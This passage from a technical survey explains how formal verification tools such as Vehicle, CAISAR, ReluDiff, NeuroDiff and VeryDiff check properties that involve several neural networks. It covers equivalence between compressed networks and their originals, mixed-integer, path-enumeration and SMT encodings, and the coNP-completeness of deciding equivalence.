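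Vehicle handles normalisation in the same way. It solves for the speed in terms of the scaled input and substitutes the result into every constraint, so the network file does not change. In the example with two normalisations, eliminating s gives exactly the constraint that f's scaled input exceeds g's by 0.2.

When an equation covers a whole vector or image, Vehicle substitutes it in one step. Solving for each element separately would be slow for large inputs, because general methods for n linear equations take time proportional to n³. Daggitt and colleagues found that compilation times for robustness and monotonicity grew linearly from 100 to 6,000 inputs. Without whole-vector substitution, compiling the robustness property quickly became impractical. The ten ACAS Xu properties, written in real units, compiled into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. These times do not include solving the queries.

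The compiler also removes unnecessary copies of a network, each of which can add a lot of solving time. The condition "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" uses f twice, but one copy is enough because both applications have the same input. Vehicle looks for inputs that the equalities in the formula force to be equal, even if they have different names. In the paper's main example, this reduces four copies of f to two.

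The compiler stops with an error if it cannot solve for a variable. With a linear equation solver, it accepts a linear normalisation but not one that takes the sine of an angle. Daggitt and colleagues also exclude formulas that alternate between "for all" and "there is". VNN-LIB excludes them too, and CAISAR does not directly support them.

Vehicle can also pass verified properties to Agda, the proof language used for the formal definition of VNN-LIB. The 2022 paper does this for a simulated car in a crosswind, whose neural controller f must keep it within 3 units of the middle of the road. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. The solver proved that |f(x, y) + 2x − y| stays below 1.25 whenever the current sensor reading x and the previous one y are between −3.25 and 3.25. An Agda proof used this bound to show that the car never leaves the road.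 If f satisfies the bound with 1.15 instead of 1.25, the proof also covers any candidate network whose output stays within 0.1 of f's on these readings.

### Networks that define the property

Some conditions, such as "the image contains a stop sign", are hard to write as formulas. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses another network, called a specification network, to detect such conditions. For example, if f controls a car and the specification network g detects stop signs, the property requires f to brake whenever g detects one. The paper's Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL) adopts Albarghouthi's notation and allows any number of network applications.

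The proof's usefulness depends on g's accuracy. If g misses a stop sign, the property does not constrain f on that image, and if f and g learned from the same data, they may both miss it. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on a different dataset and preferably with a different architecture.

A specification network can also define the set of inputs on which a property must hold. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does so poorly on inputs unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues therefore require a property to hold only where the reconstruction error is small. For equivalence, this would give a formula with three networks, in which f and g must agree wherever an autoencoder h reproduces the input well. This set can cover the whole range of typical inputs, unlike a box around one image, but it may also include strange inputs that h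 reproduces well.

Xie and colleagues tested three properties, including ε-equivalence. For ε-equivalence, they compared pairs of small networks trained on handwritten digits or German traffic signs, with ten tolerances from 0.05 to 0.14 and five repetitions, for a total of 100 queries. The solver found a counterexample to every one, as one would expect for separately trained networks with no limit on their inputs.

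Xie and colleagues modified Marabou, a solver for ReLU networks, to read several networks without merging them and to track which variables belong to which network. They report that the solver's core needed no substantial changes.

DNNP is the property language of DNNV, a Python-based platform that *CAISAR* (2022) calls the most similar to CAISAR. Like CAISAR, DNNV passes properties to a range of solvers. Daggitt and colleagues state that existing languages, including those of DNNV and CAISAR, let a property apply only one network, and only once. CAISAR's equality example contradicts this, so their claim about DNNP may be unreliable too.

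| Language | What one formula can contain | What the solver receives |
|---|---|---|
| WhyML in CAISAR | Several networks or support vector machines, including compositions | One merged network and a query about it |
| Vehicle | Any number of networks, repeated or nested | VNN-LIB 2.0 queries about the original files |
| NESAL | Any number of networks, including repeated uses | Constraints for a modified version of Marabou |
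| DNNP | One application of one network, according to Daggitt and colleagues | A query in the solver's own format |

CAISAR was first released in 2022. Version 4.0 added operations for quantised networks, and version 5.0, released in December 2025, added global robustness. The OCaml page *package caisar* now lists version 6.0.

### What the solvers could answer

Alberti and colleagues measured the overhead of building normalisation into the network on ten ACAS Xu properties, each checked on one of the 45 networks. They gave each solver the usual query in scaled units and a version in real units, with the conversion added to the network's graph.

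The solver nnenum settled all ten properties in scaled units and seven in real units. It crashed on the other three because of a known bug in how it reads ONNX files. For the seven it settled, the conversion added at most three seconds. PyRAT settled six properties in scaled units but only two in real units. Its time on one property rose from 19 seconds to 38. It proved another in 13 seconds in scaled units but timed out after about four minutes in real units. Marabou could not read any of the ten converted networks because it does not support the Concat operator.

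Marabou's Python interface, maraboupy, supports more operations but gave wrong answers. In real units, each of its four answers was a counterexample to a property that nnenum proved. In scaled units, it still reported a counterexample to one property that Marabou itself verified. Alberti and colleagues suspect rounding errors, because CAISAR writes its specifications in double precision while the ACAS Xu networks use single precision.

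They attribute at least some of the slowdown to the way CAISAR splits vectors into single numbers, since solvers work best on whole tensors. Normalisation does not need extra nodes. If a neuron in the first layer computes 3x + 1 and x is (s − 100)/50, the neuron can compute 0.06s − 5 directly from s. Changing all the first-layer weights this way would keep the graph the same size, but the new weights would be rounded, so the network might no longer compute exactly what the deployed one does.

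Alberti and colleagues' first test with several networks used two in sequence. The first network receives each example in a dataset with changes of up to 0.01 and passes its output to the second, which must give the correct label the highest score. Nnenum and PyRAT timed out after an hour. Maraboupy returned "invalid", which Alberti and colleagues say most likely means that it found a counterexample. Because Maraboupy produced false counterexamples on ACAS Xu, this result is weak evidence unless someone runs the two networks on the input it found. The paper reports no such check.

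Every solver timed out on the equality property with δ = 0.125. CAISAR can pass properties of several networks to unmodified solvers, but it obtained no confirmed answers for such properties in these tests.

Translating a model into a general graph can make verification much slower, even when the solver succeeds. In another test, CAISAR converted a support vector machine into a network graph and used PyRAT to check its robustness on ten images. The answers matched those of SAVer, a tool built for support vector machines, but each took about 20 seconds instead of about 45 milliseconds.

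### Merged or separate networks

Merging makes sense when the available solver accepts only one network. A merged network can also include operations that VNN-LIB lacks. ONNX has a softmax operation, for example, so a merged network could compute the reference network's confidence directly instead of using a bound on the margin. The solver would still have to support softmax, and CAISAR's translation is limited to simple arithmetic. Alberti and colleagues list confidence-based properties as future work.

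Like Roy and colleagues, Daggitt and colleagues object that nobody deploys the merged file. A proof about the merged file applies to the original networks only if the merging program copied them correctly. If the program swapped two inputs of g, the solver might prove a property of a network that nobody uses. Comparing the merged file with the originals on a sample of inputs would catch many such mistakes, but not all. Counterexamples are less of a problem, because one can run the original networks on them and see whether the property fails.

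Merging also hides which neurons of f and g correspond. A solver could try to recover the pairs by comparing the two halves of the graph. In a native VNN-LIB 2.0 query, an isomorphic-to line supplies these pairs, which differential verification uses to bound the difference between the networks directly.

Declaring the networks separately does not by itself provide this advantage. The part of VNN-LIB 2.0 that Daggitt and colleagues' paper targets has no equal-to or isomorphic-to lines, and its example declares two copies of f without stating that they are the same network. Xie and colleagues' modified Marabou tracks which network each variable belongs to, but its largely unchanged core must still search through the ReLUs of both networks together.

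## Proving closeness by tracking differences between the networks

Suppose a verifier has proved that the outputs of two networks, f and g, both lie between 0 and 1 on some input set. These ranges imply only that f(x) − g(x) lies between −1 and 1. The bound is the same even when g is an exact copy of f and the true difference is 0, because the ranges do not include the information that both networks receive the same input.

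Merging the networks lets a verifier write each neuron's value as a formula in the shared inputs, so that common terms cancel. For example, if a neuron in f receives x and its counterpart in g receives 0.9x, the difference is 0.1x. But if x can be positive or negative, no linear formula describes the ReLU exactly, so the verifier has to approximate it. It approximates the two neurons separately and their errors don't cancel, which limits how much merging helps.

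*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) uses differential verification, which bounds the differences between corresponding neurons of two networks. For comparison, Paulsen, Wang and Wang merged a network with a copy of itself and ran two single-network verifiers on the result. DeepPoly could not prove that the outputs were close, however long it ran, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. ReluDiff took less than a second.

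### Bounding the difference layer by layer

Pair each neuron of f with the neuron in the same position in g. Let h be the values that enter a layer of f, h′ the values that enter the same layer of g, and W and W′ the two weight matrices. Adding and subtracting W′h gives

```
Wh − W′h′ = W′(h − h′) + (W − W′)h
```

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second is the new difference that this layer's weights introduce. If the layers also add constants b and b′, they add b − b′ to the difference. For two copies of one network, h − h′ is zero at the input and W − W′ is zero in every layer, so the bound stays exactly zero through to the output.

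The other step is the ReLU. For any two numbers a and a′, ReLU(a) − ReLU(a′) lies between 0 and a − a′. If both numbers are positive, the difference does not change, and if both are negative, it becomes zero. If only one is negative, the ReLU raises it to zero, which brings them closer together. For example, if a = 3 and a′ = −2, the difference shrinks from 5 to 3. So if a difference lies between l and u before the ReLU, it lies between min(l, 0) and max(u, 0) after it.

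Take an input x between −1 and 1. The network f multiplies x by 1, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by 2, while g uses the weights 0.9 and 2.1. Before the ReLU the two neurons differ by 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the ReLU cannot widen this range. The neuron in f outputs a value h between 0 and 1. At the output,

```
2h − 2.1h′ = 2.1(h − h′) + (2 − 2.1)h
```

which lies in 2.1·[−0.1, 0.1] − 0.1·[0, 1] = [−0.31, 0.21].

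Bounding each network separately puts f between 0 and 2 and g between 0 and 1.89, which shows only that the difference lies between −1.89 and 2. Separate bounds therefore prove ε-equivalence only for ε = 2, while tracking the difference proves it for ε = 0.31. The true difference is 0.11·ReLU(x), which lies between 0 and 0.11.

Much of the remaining error comes from treating the two terms as independent. The upper bound of 0.21 would require h − h′ to be 0.1 while h is 0, but h − h′ reaches 0.1 only at x = 1, where h is 1.

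Splitting the input range at zero removes the error. For negative x, both neurons output 0, and so do both networks. For positive x, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so the verifier can keep the formula 2.1·0.1x − 0.1x = 0.11x. Together, the two halves give the exact range of the difference, from 0 to 0.11.

### ReluDiff

ReluDiff combines these steps. It first computes bounds for each network, because bounding the second term of the formula requires the range of h and the effect of a ReLU on a difference depends on the signs of the two neurons' inputs. A neuron can be active on the whole input region, inactive on all of it, or unstable, meaning its input may have either sign. Two neurons therefore have nine possible combinations of states, and ReluDiff has a rule for each.

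Some of these rules are tighter than the general one. If the neuron in f is active and has input a, and the input of its counterpart is smaller by d, the difference after the ReLU is exactly min(a, d). For example, if a lies between 1 and 3 and d between 0.5 and 2, the difference lies between 0.5 and 2, whereas the general rule gives a range from 0 to 2. ReluDiff keeps its bounds as formulas in the inputs while both neurons are stable. When one is unstable, it usually has to replace the formulas with plain numbers.

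If the bound on the output difference is within ε, the proof is finished. Otherwise, ReluDiff tests sample inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it halves the range of one input and analyses both halves. To choose which input to split, it estimates how fast the difference between the networks changes with each input and multiplies this rate by the width of that input's range. In one of Paulsen and colleagues' examples, a network's output depends most on x₁, so a verifier for single networks would split x₁. But the slopes of the two networks differ by only 0.1 in x₁ and by up to 1 in x₂, so ReluDiff splits x₂.

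The tests covered 49 fully connected networks: the 45 ACAS Xu networks, three digit classifiers for MNIST, and one network that recognises activities such as walking from a smartphone's motion sensors. The largest digit classifier had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The candidates came from very mild compression, which shortened each weight from a 32-bit to a 16-bit floating-point number. With a limit of 30 minutes per query, ReluDiff proved 745 of the 842 queries, ReluVal 413 and DeepPoly 322.

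On one ACAS Xu input region, ReluDiff resolved all 42 networks in under 50 seconds, while ReluVal took more than six hours and left eight undecided. ReluVal checked more than 66 million pieces of the input region, compared with about 66,000 for ReluDiff. On the region where the intruder is far away and much slower, ReluDiff was only 1.7 times as fast as ReluVal, though it proved 28 of 45 queries and ReluVal proved 7.

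Half of the 600 image queries allowed every pixel to change by up to 3 grey levels. For a classifier with two layers of 512 neurons, ReluDiff proved all 100 of these in 78 seconds, while the other tools proved none. For the largest classifier, ReluDiff proved 22. Splitting is less effective when every pixel can change, because halving the range of one pixel out of 784 barely shrinks the input region. The other 300 queries let three randomly chosen pixels take any value and kept the rest fixed. These were much easier, and ReluDiff proved all of them, ReluVal 297 and DeepPoly 280.

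These proofs guarantee less than ε-equivalence, because ReluDiff compares only the score of one target class and the other scores could differ by more than ε. The tolerances were also fairly loose. For ACAS Xu, ε was 0.05 on scores between −0.5 and 0.5, which is 5% of the full range.

### NeuroDiff

Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, made two changes to ReluDiff that reduce the error at unstable neurons. The first is to keep a formula where ReluDiff would use numbers. If the difference d before the ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, ReluDiff in general allows any value from l to u afterwards, whatever d is. NeuroDiff uses two sloping bounds instead:

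```
(d − u)·(−l)/(u − l)  ≤  difference after ReLU  ≤  (d − l)·u/(u − l)
```

In the small example, d is 0.1x, l is −0.1 and u is 0.1, so the difference after the ReLU lies between 0.05x − 0.05 and 0.05x + 0.05. For any x, this band is half as wide as the one from −0.1 to 0.1. The value h = ReLU(x) in f also has sloping bounds, 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. Substituting both pairs of bounds into the formula for the output shows that the output difference lies between 0.055x − 0.155 and 0.055x + 0.105, and so between −0.21 and 0.16.

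The second change represents some of the differences with variables. Suppose that one neuron's difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and that it reaches the output along two paths whose contributions cancel. If the verifier passes on only the range, it computes [−0.1, 0.1] − [−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.2, 0.2]. If it instead represents the difference with a variable s, it computes s − s = 0.

NeuroDiff cannot add a variable for every unstable neuron, because each new variable enlarges the matrices that NeuroDiff has to multiply. For the same reason, a new variable cannot be defined in terms of earlier ones, so adding a variable in a later layer removes the earlier ones from that neuron's formula. NeuroDiff therefore adds variables for a limited number of differences, starting with the earliest layers, because errors there pass through the most layers afterwards.

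Paulsen and Wang illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and a candidate whose weights they rounded to whole numbers. Bounding each network separately puts the output difference between −21.83 and 21.12. ReluDiff narrows this to between −3.11 and 2.56, the sloping bounds to between −1.97 and 1.42, and the named differences to between −1.65 and 1.18.

The experiments used the same 49 networks and 16-bit candidates as ReluDiff's. Paulsen and Wang first gave ReluDiff better bounds for the individual networks, so that any further gain would come from how NeuroDiff handles differences. With ε = 0.05, NeuroDiff proved every ACAS Xu query, and the improved ReluDiff proved all but two. With ε = 0.01, NeuroDiff proved 138 of 143 queries and ReluDiff proved 91, according to the paper's table. On one input region, NeuroDiff took 3.8 seconds for 42 networks, while ReluDiff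 took two and a half hours and left five undecided.

On the largest digit classifier, NeuroDiff could handle changes of up to 6 grey levels per pixel, while ReluDiff began to struggle at 4. The larger range is only 1.5 times as wide for each pixel, but over 784 pixels this gives a region with about 10¹³⁸ times the volume, the figure Paulsen and Wang cite. In another test, 24 randomly chosen pixels could take any value and the rest stayed fixed. NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 such queries, and ReluDiff proved one.

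The two changes work much better together. For pixel changes of up to 8 grey levels, the table shows the average ε that each version could prove without splitting the input region.

| Version | Average ε proved |
|---|---|
| Improved ReluDiff | 3.80 |
| With named differences only | 3.77 |
| With sloping bounds only | 2.39 |
| NeuroDiff, with both | 1.30 |

### VeryDiff

NeuroDiff keeps track of only some of its approximation errors. VeryDiff, the tool of Teuber and colleagues, gives a symbol to every one of them by using zonotopes. A zonotope describes a set of vectors by giving each component the form

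```
c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + gₙεₙ,   with every εᵢ between −1 and 1
```

The number c is the centre, and the εᵢ are unknowns that all components share. (They are unrelated to the tolerance ε.) For example, 3 + ε₁ represents the range from 2 to 4. If two components are 3 + ε₁ and 1 + ε₁, each varies by 2, but their difference is always 2. A component's smallest and largest values are c − Σ|gᵢ| and c + Σ|gᵢ|.

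Multiplying by weights and adding constants turns a zonotope into another zonotope exactly. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier scales the input formula, then adds a constant and a new unknown that covers the approximation error. For example, if the input is ε₁, the output becomes 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, a band that contains ReLU(ε₁) for every ε₁ between −1 and 1.

VeryDiff carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for f, one for g and one for their difference, which starts at zero. In the small example they are:

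| Step | f | g | Difference f − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | ε₁ | 0.9ε₁ | 0.1ε₁ |
| After the ReLU | 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ | 0.225 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.225ε₃ | 0.05ε₁ + 0.05ε₄ |
| Output | 0.5 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ | 0.4725 + 0.945ε₁ + 0.4725ε₃ | −0.0225 + 0.055ε₁ − 0.0225ε₃ + 0.1ε₄ |

In the last entry, the output difference lies between −0.2 and 0.155. A verifier without the third zonotope would have to subtract the output of g from that of f. The ε₁ terms would almost cancel, but 0.5ε₂ and 0.4725ε₃ would not, because ε₂ and ε₃ are separate unknowns. The result would lie between −1 and 1.055, a narrower range than separate intervals give but several times wider than the range from the third zonotope.

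At the ReLU, VeryDiff uses the same sloping band as NeuroDiff, 0.05x ± 0.05. Its final range is slightly narrower here because it splits the product differently, as W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′. Its more important advantage is that in a deeper network, the unknown ε₄ remains in the formulas of all later layers, where its contributions along different paths can cancel.

To prove ε-equivalence, VeryDiff checks that every output of the difference zonotope stays within the tolerance. If the check fails, VeryDiff halves the range of one input and repeats the analysis on both halves. Teuber and colleagues do not claim that this procedure is complete.

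They tested much heavier compression than the earlier studies. Some candidates had lost 5% to 30% of their neurons, and others 21% or 51% of their weights, followed by further training that also changed the remaining weights. The largest networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The time limit was two minutes per query, or ten for confidence-based equivalence.

On the ACAS Xu queries with ε = 0.05, VeryDiff proved 150 of 306 and found counterexamples for 153. In half of the queries, then, the pruned network was not equivalent to the original on the given region, even though queries that failed at the region's centre had been excluded. The best competitor, α,β-CROWN, is a general verifier for single networks. It analysed the merged pair and proved 121 queries. VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on the queries that both solved. It was 141 times as fast as Marabou,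 another general verifier, and 37 times as fast as NNEquiv, an equivalence checker that does not track weight differences.

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with NeuroDiff on the weaker property that NeuroDiff checks, which concerns a single score. VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu queries to NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 MNIST queries to NeuroDiff's 410. Its median speed-up over NeuroDiff was 43 times on ACAS Xu and 4.5 times on MNIST.

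These comparisons make differential verification look somewhat better than it is. Teuber and colleagues ran every tool on a single processor thread, although they consider Marabou, not α,β-CROWN, the fastest verifier that needs only a CPU. The tools also vary in much more than how they treat differences between the networks. A fairer test is to switch off VeryDiff's third zonotope and leave everything else unchanged. The table gives the number of queries proved.

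| Property and networks | Queries | VeryDiff | Without the difference zonotope | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence, ACAS Xu, neurons pruned | 306 | 150 | 149 | 121 |
| ε-equivalence, MNIST, neurons pruned | 701 | 352 | 23 | 175 |
| ε-equivalence, MNIST, weights pruned, retrained | 3,200 | 484 | 106 | not tested |
| Top-1, MNIST, neurons pruned | 1,199 | 885 | 895 | not tested |
| Top-1, MNIST, weights pruned, retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 | not tested |
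| Confidence-based, particle jets | 1,600 | 77 | 73 | 18 |
| Confidence-based, rice, pruned only | 640 | 236 | 200 | not tested |
| Confidence-based, rice, pruned and retrained | 1,152 | 347 | 339 | not tested |

On ACAS Xu, the difference zonotope added one proof, and VeryDiff typically ran slightly slower with it. These networks have only five inputs, so splitting can make the regions small enough for ordinary zonotopes to work. Splitting that finely is impractical with 784 inputs, where the difference zonotope raised the number of proofs from 23 to 352. On the particle-jet networks, VeryDiff kept most of its lead over α,β-CROWN with the difference zonotope off, so most of that lead must come from something else in the tool or from the test conditions.

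VeryDiff is also weaker at refuting properties. On the MNIST networks with pruned neurons, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples to ε-equivalence and VeryDiff found 62. Teuber and colleagues suspect this is because α,β-CROWN first searches for counterexamples with adversarial attacks, which VeryDiff lacks. An engineer could run such a search first and use VeryDiff on the queries where it finds no counterexample.

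### Why top-1 equivalence does not benefit

For top-1 equivalence, the difference zonotope slightly reduced the number of proofs. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding top-1 equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete, the same complexity as ε-equivalence, so greater theoretical difficulty does not explain the reduction.

With two classes, let p be the lead of the first class over the second in f, and q the same lead in g. Suppose differential verification has shown that p and q differ by at most D. Top-1 equivalence requires q ≥ 0 wherever p ≥ 0, but p ≥ 0 implies only that q ≥ −D, so g might still choose the other class. However small D is, the proof fails unless D is zero or the bound is one-sided, so that q never falls below p. Baninajjar and colleagues use the one-sided bound.

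On a small box, f's top class may lead by a clear margin everywhere. The bound on the difference would then be enough to prove that g picks the same class, but it is seldom needed, because if g is similar to f, its top class probably leads by a clear margin too, and ordinary bounds on g can show this directly. Computing the difference zonotope takes time that the tool could have spent splitting the input.

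Confidence-based equivalence requires agreement only where f is confident, which gives the argument some slack. A confidence threshold κ implies a lead of at least t = ln(κ/(1 − κ)), so

```
q ≥ p − D ≥ t − D
```

The two networks agree whenever D ≤ t, which is about 2.2 at 90% confidence.

VeryDiff checks each pair of classes with linear programming, without computing D separately. It finds the largest lead that the second class can have over the first in g while f prefers the first by at least t. The constraints come from the three zonotopes and include that the output of f equals the output of g plus their difference. The pair passes if this lead is not positive. Using zonotopes for the whole output vector also lets differences shared by both scores cancel. If both scores differ between the networks by the same unknown amount 0.5ε₄, each score can be off by 0.5, but the lead does not change.

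The gain from tracking differences depends on the confidence threshold. On queries that both versions of VeryDiff solved at 99% confidence, the difference zonotope made the tool up to 677 times as fast. Near a threshold of 50%, t approaches zero and the problem becomes ordinary top-1 equivalence. At 99.99999%, f reaches the threshold on so little of the region that VeryDiff does not need the difference zonotope. The version without it proved three particle-jet queries that the full version did not, all at this threshold. Teuber and colleagues conjecture that the method works best with thresholds between 50% and 90%.

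### Matching neurons and small weight changes

Differential verification depends on pairing neurons that compute the same thing. Let f compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, and let g be the same network with its two hidden neurons swapped. The two networks compute the same function, but the verifier pairs a neuron whose input is x with one whose input is −x, so their inputs differ by 2x. For x between −1 and 1, interval bounds on the differences put the output difference between −2 and 2, which is no tighter than bounding each network separately. Reordering g's neurons to match f's first would give a difference of zero.

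Pruning and retraining usually preserve the pairing between neurons because they start from the reference network. The networks must have the same number of layers, but the layers can differ in width. Replacing a pruned neuron with one whose weights are all zero keeps the rest aligned. Two networks from separate training runs may have the same shape but no natural pairing, and a distilled student often differs from its teacher in shape too.

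Even with a correct pairing, larger weight changes make W − W′ larger and the bounds looser. Teuber and colleagues tested this on the rice networks, measuring the change as the sum of the absolute differences between all the weights. Where the sum was below 20, the difference zonotope sped up VeryDiff by a median factor of more than 100. The benefit was greatest for sums below 100 and declined beyond that. The sum depends on the size of a network as well as on how much each weight has changed, so these numbers cannot serve as limits for other networks.

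Depth causes a second kind of growth, because every layer multiplies the difference it receives by its weights. If the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 3 and the verifier keeps only numerical ranges, a difference of 0.01 can grow to 2.43 after five layers, even if those layers are identical in both networks. Keeping formulas or zonotopes lets some of this growth cancel, but each unstable ReLU adds a new error. Tracking differences helped Teuber and colleagues less on networks with four hidden layers than on those with two, and they suggest making networks wider instead of deeper if one plans to verify their equivalence.

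All three tools were tested only on fully connected ReLU networks with at most 4,096 hidden neurons. Paulsen and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to adding convolutional layers or other activation functions, but did not try it. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the tools would perform on large image models or language models, which have different kinds of layers and many more of them.

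Rounding can also make the deployed network behave differently from the one in the proof. ReluDiff rounds its bounds outward, so that rounding errors in its own calculations cannot make them too narrow. But the computer that runs the network also rounds, and Teuber and colleagues note that outward rounding does not cover those errors. They left the 16-bit networks out of their tests for this reason. An analysis that uses 16-bit weights but treats all other arithmetic as exact can miss part of the change that compression causes.

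### Two runs of one network

The same formula applies to two runs of a single network on different inputs. The weights are then equal, so W − W′ is zero, but the input difference is nonzero. In the small example, suppose f runs on two inputs that differ by at most 0.1. The difference is at most 0.1 before and after the ReLU, and at most 0.2 at the output. This output bound is exact, whereas bounding each run separately would allow a difference of 2. In 2026, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues applied differential zonotopes to this setting to prove global robustness for inputs that the network classifies with confidence.

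Teuber and colleagues discuss two other verifiers that track how several runs relate, RaVeN and RACoon, both from 2024. RaVeN uses a relational abstract domain, which represents sets of values by recording relations between the runs as well as the range of each run. RACoon uses information from several runs to tighten the bounds on each. Both assume that every run uses the same network, so neither can compare a pruned network with its original. Checking equivalence properties would also require redesigning RACoon's approximations.

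## Using complete solvers, and what they achieve

Complete solvers do not need the pairing between the two networks' neurons that differential verification requires. Even with that pairing, the bounds from differential verification can be too loose. A ReLU is linear in each of its two cases, active and inactive, so once a complete solver fixes the case of every ReLU in both networks, each network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming can find the largest difference exactly.

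A complete solver easily handles the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and its copy with swapped neurons, a pair on which differential verification fails. Both networks compute x for positive inputs and −x for negative ones, so their difference is zero in each case.

The difficulty is the number of combinations of cases, which can reach 2⁶⁰⁰ for two ACAS Xu networks because together they contain 600 ReLUs. Mixed-integer programming, region enumeration and SMT solving each have a way to avoid trying most of them.

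### A mixed-integer program over both networks

A mixed-integer program maximises a linear formula under linear constraints, with the extra condition that some variables must be whole numbers. Kleine Büning and colleagues write both networks and the equivalence property as one such program. Each ReLU gets a variable z that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. Let a be the input of the ReLU, which lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and let h be its output. The constraints are:

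```
h ≥ 0          h ≤ u·z
h ≥ a          h ≤ a − l·(1 − z)          z is 0 or 1
```

If z = 1, the constraints force h to equal a, and a cannot be negative because h cannot. If z = 0, they force h to equal 0, and a cannot be positive. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign on the whole region needs no z, because it is linear there.

Both networks use the same input variables. To prove ε-equivalence, the solver maximises fᵢ − gᵢ and gᵢ − fᵢ for each output i and checks that neither maximum exceeds ε.

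A small example from differential verification compares f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) with g(x) = 2.1·ReLU(0.9x) for x between −1 and 1. The solver first lets each ReLU's variable z take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program. This relaxation only shows that f − g lies between −0.945 and 1. The solver then branches, setting z for f's ReLU to 0 in one program and to 1 in another. Together, the two programs give the exact upper bound on f − g, which is 0.11. Branching on g's ReLU in the same way gives the exact lower bound, which is 0.

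The method depends on tight bounds l and u. At a = 0, where the true value of h is 0, the relaxed program allows h to reach 0.5 if a is known to lie between −1 and 1, but 50 if a is known only to lie between −100 and 100. Tools therefore tighten these bounds before the main search.

### Enumerating the regions the networks share

In 2021, Teuber and colleagues extended geometric path enumeration from one network to two. The algorithm sends a set of inputs through f, one neuron at a time. If a neuron is active on only part of the set, the algorithm splits the set at the boundary and continues with each piece. It then sends the pieces through g, splitting them further in the same way. Both networks are linear on each final piece, so a linear program can find the largest difference between their outputs there.

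Suppose f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) and g(x) = 2.1·ReLU(0.9x + 0.009), again for x between −1 and 1. The ReLU in f splits the interval at 0, and the ReLU in g splits it at −0.01.

| Inputs | f | g | Range of f − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.01 to 0 | 0 | 1.89x + 0.0189 | −0.0189 to 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 2x | 1.89x + 0.0189 | −0.0189 to 0.0911 |

The networks are therefore ε-equivalent for every ε from 0.0911 upwards, and for no smaller one.

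To check top-1 equivalence, the algorithm also divides each final piece according to which class f scores highest, then computes the largest margin by which any other class can outscore that class in g. With ten classes, this takes up to 90 linear programs per piece.

Two nearly identical networks change their formulas in nearly the same places, so the algorithm produces many narrow pieces like the middle one in the example. Linear-programming software handles very small regions badly. In one case, Teuber and colleagues' solver gave drastically different maxima for the same problem, depending on earlier queries. They now use exact fractions to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it. For networks that differ only in truncated weights, they recommend differential verification instead.

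Cutting at every neuron is also slow. On nine pairs of networks, the exact version took 54,390 seconds in total. Later versions first approximate the ReLUs with zonotopes and cut only where the approximation is too loose to prove the property. Cutting at the earliest undecided neuron reduced the total to 2,489 seconds, and using simpler linear programs reduced it to 1,631. The final version, NNEquiv-L, estimates how many cuts each path will need based on how many the previous path needed, and took 1,553 seconds.

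When the algorithm instead always guessed the largest number of cuts that any earlier path had needed, the total rose to 19,191 seconds. A simulated version that was given the right number in advance took 635 seconds, so better guesses could still save more than half of the algorithm's normal running time.

### SMT solving

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver searches for values that make a logical formula true, and the formula can include arithmetic. A ReLU with input a and output h becomes the statement "either a ≥ 0 and h = a, or a < 0 and h = 0". The query also requires that the two networks receive the same input and that their outputs violate the relation.

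The solver picks a case for one ReLU after another and checks whether its choices are consistent. If they are not, it identifies the conflicting choices and never combines them again. In the first example, f's ReLU receives x and g's receives 0.9x, so f's cannot be inactive while g's receives a positive input. In a larger network, a solver that has learned this can skip that combination whatever cases it picks for the other ReLUs.

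The formula can combine conditions freely with "and" and "or", so one encoding covers ε-equivalence, top-1 equivalence and the top-k relations. Eleftheriadis and colleagues describe their encoding as the first SMT encoding of equivalence checking and expect network size to be its main limitation. Their results support this expectation, since proofs were slow for networks with only ten binary inputs and the method timed out on the lane-keeping networks.

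### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding ε-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because whenever two networks are not ε-equivalent, there is a counterexample that anyone can check quickly by running both networks on it. The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide ε-equivalence for all pairs of networks in time polynomial in their size.

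The proof starts from a question about a single network N: does any input satisfy a given list of linear constraints on N's input and output? The authors of *Reluplex* had already shown this question to be NP-complete. Teuber and colleagues turn it into a question about two networks. One is N itself. The other computes N's output and adds a number d to it. Let v be the largest amount by which an input violates any of the constraints, with v ≤ 0 if it satisfies them all. A few extra ReLUs can compute v and then

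```
d = max(0, 2ε − max(0, v + ε))
```

If the input satisfies every constraint, then v ≤ 0 and d is at least ε; otherwise, v > 0 and d is below ε. The two networks therefore differ by ε or more exactly on the inputs that satisfy the constraints. Suppose the only constraint is that N's output is at most 3, and ε is 0.1. Where N outputs 2.95, v is −0.05 and the networks differ by 0.15. Where N outputs 3.05, they differ by only 0.05. The proof defines ε-equivalence as a difference strictly below ε, so a tool that decides ε-equivalence could also be used to answer the question about N.

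In this construction, one network contains an exact copy of the other. Sharing most of their weights therefore does not make two networks easy to check in the worst case.

### Times on networks of different shapes

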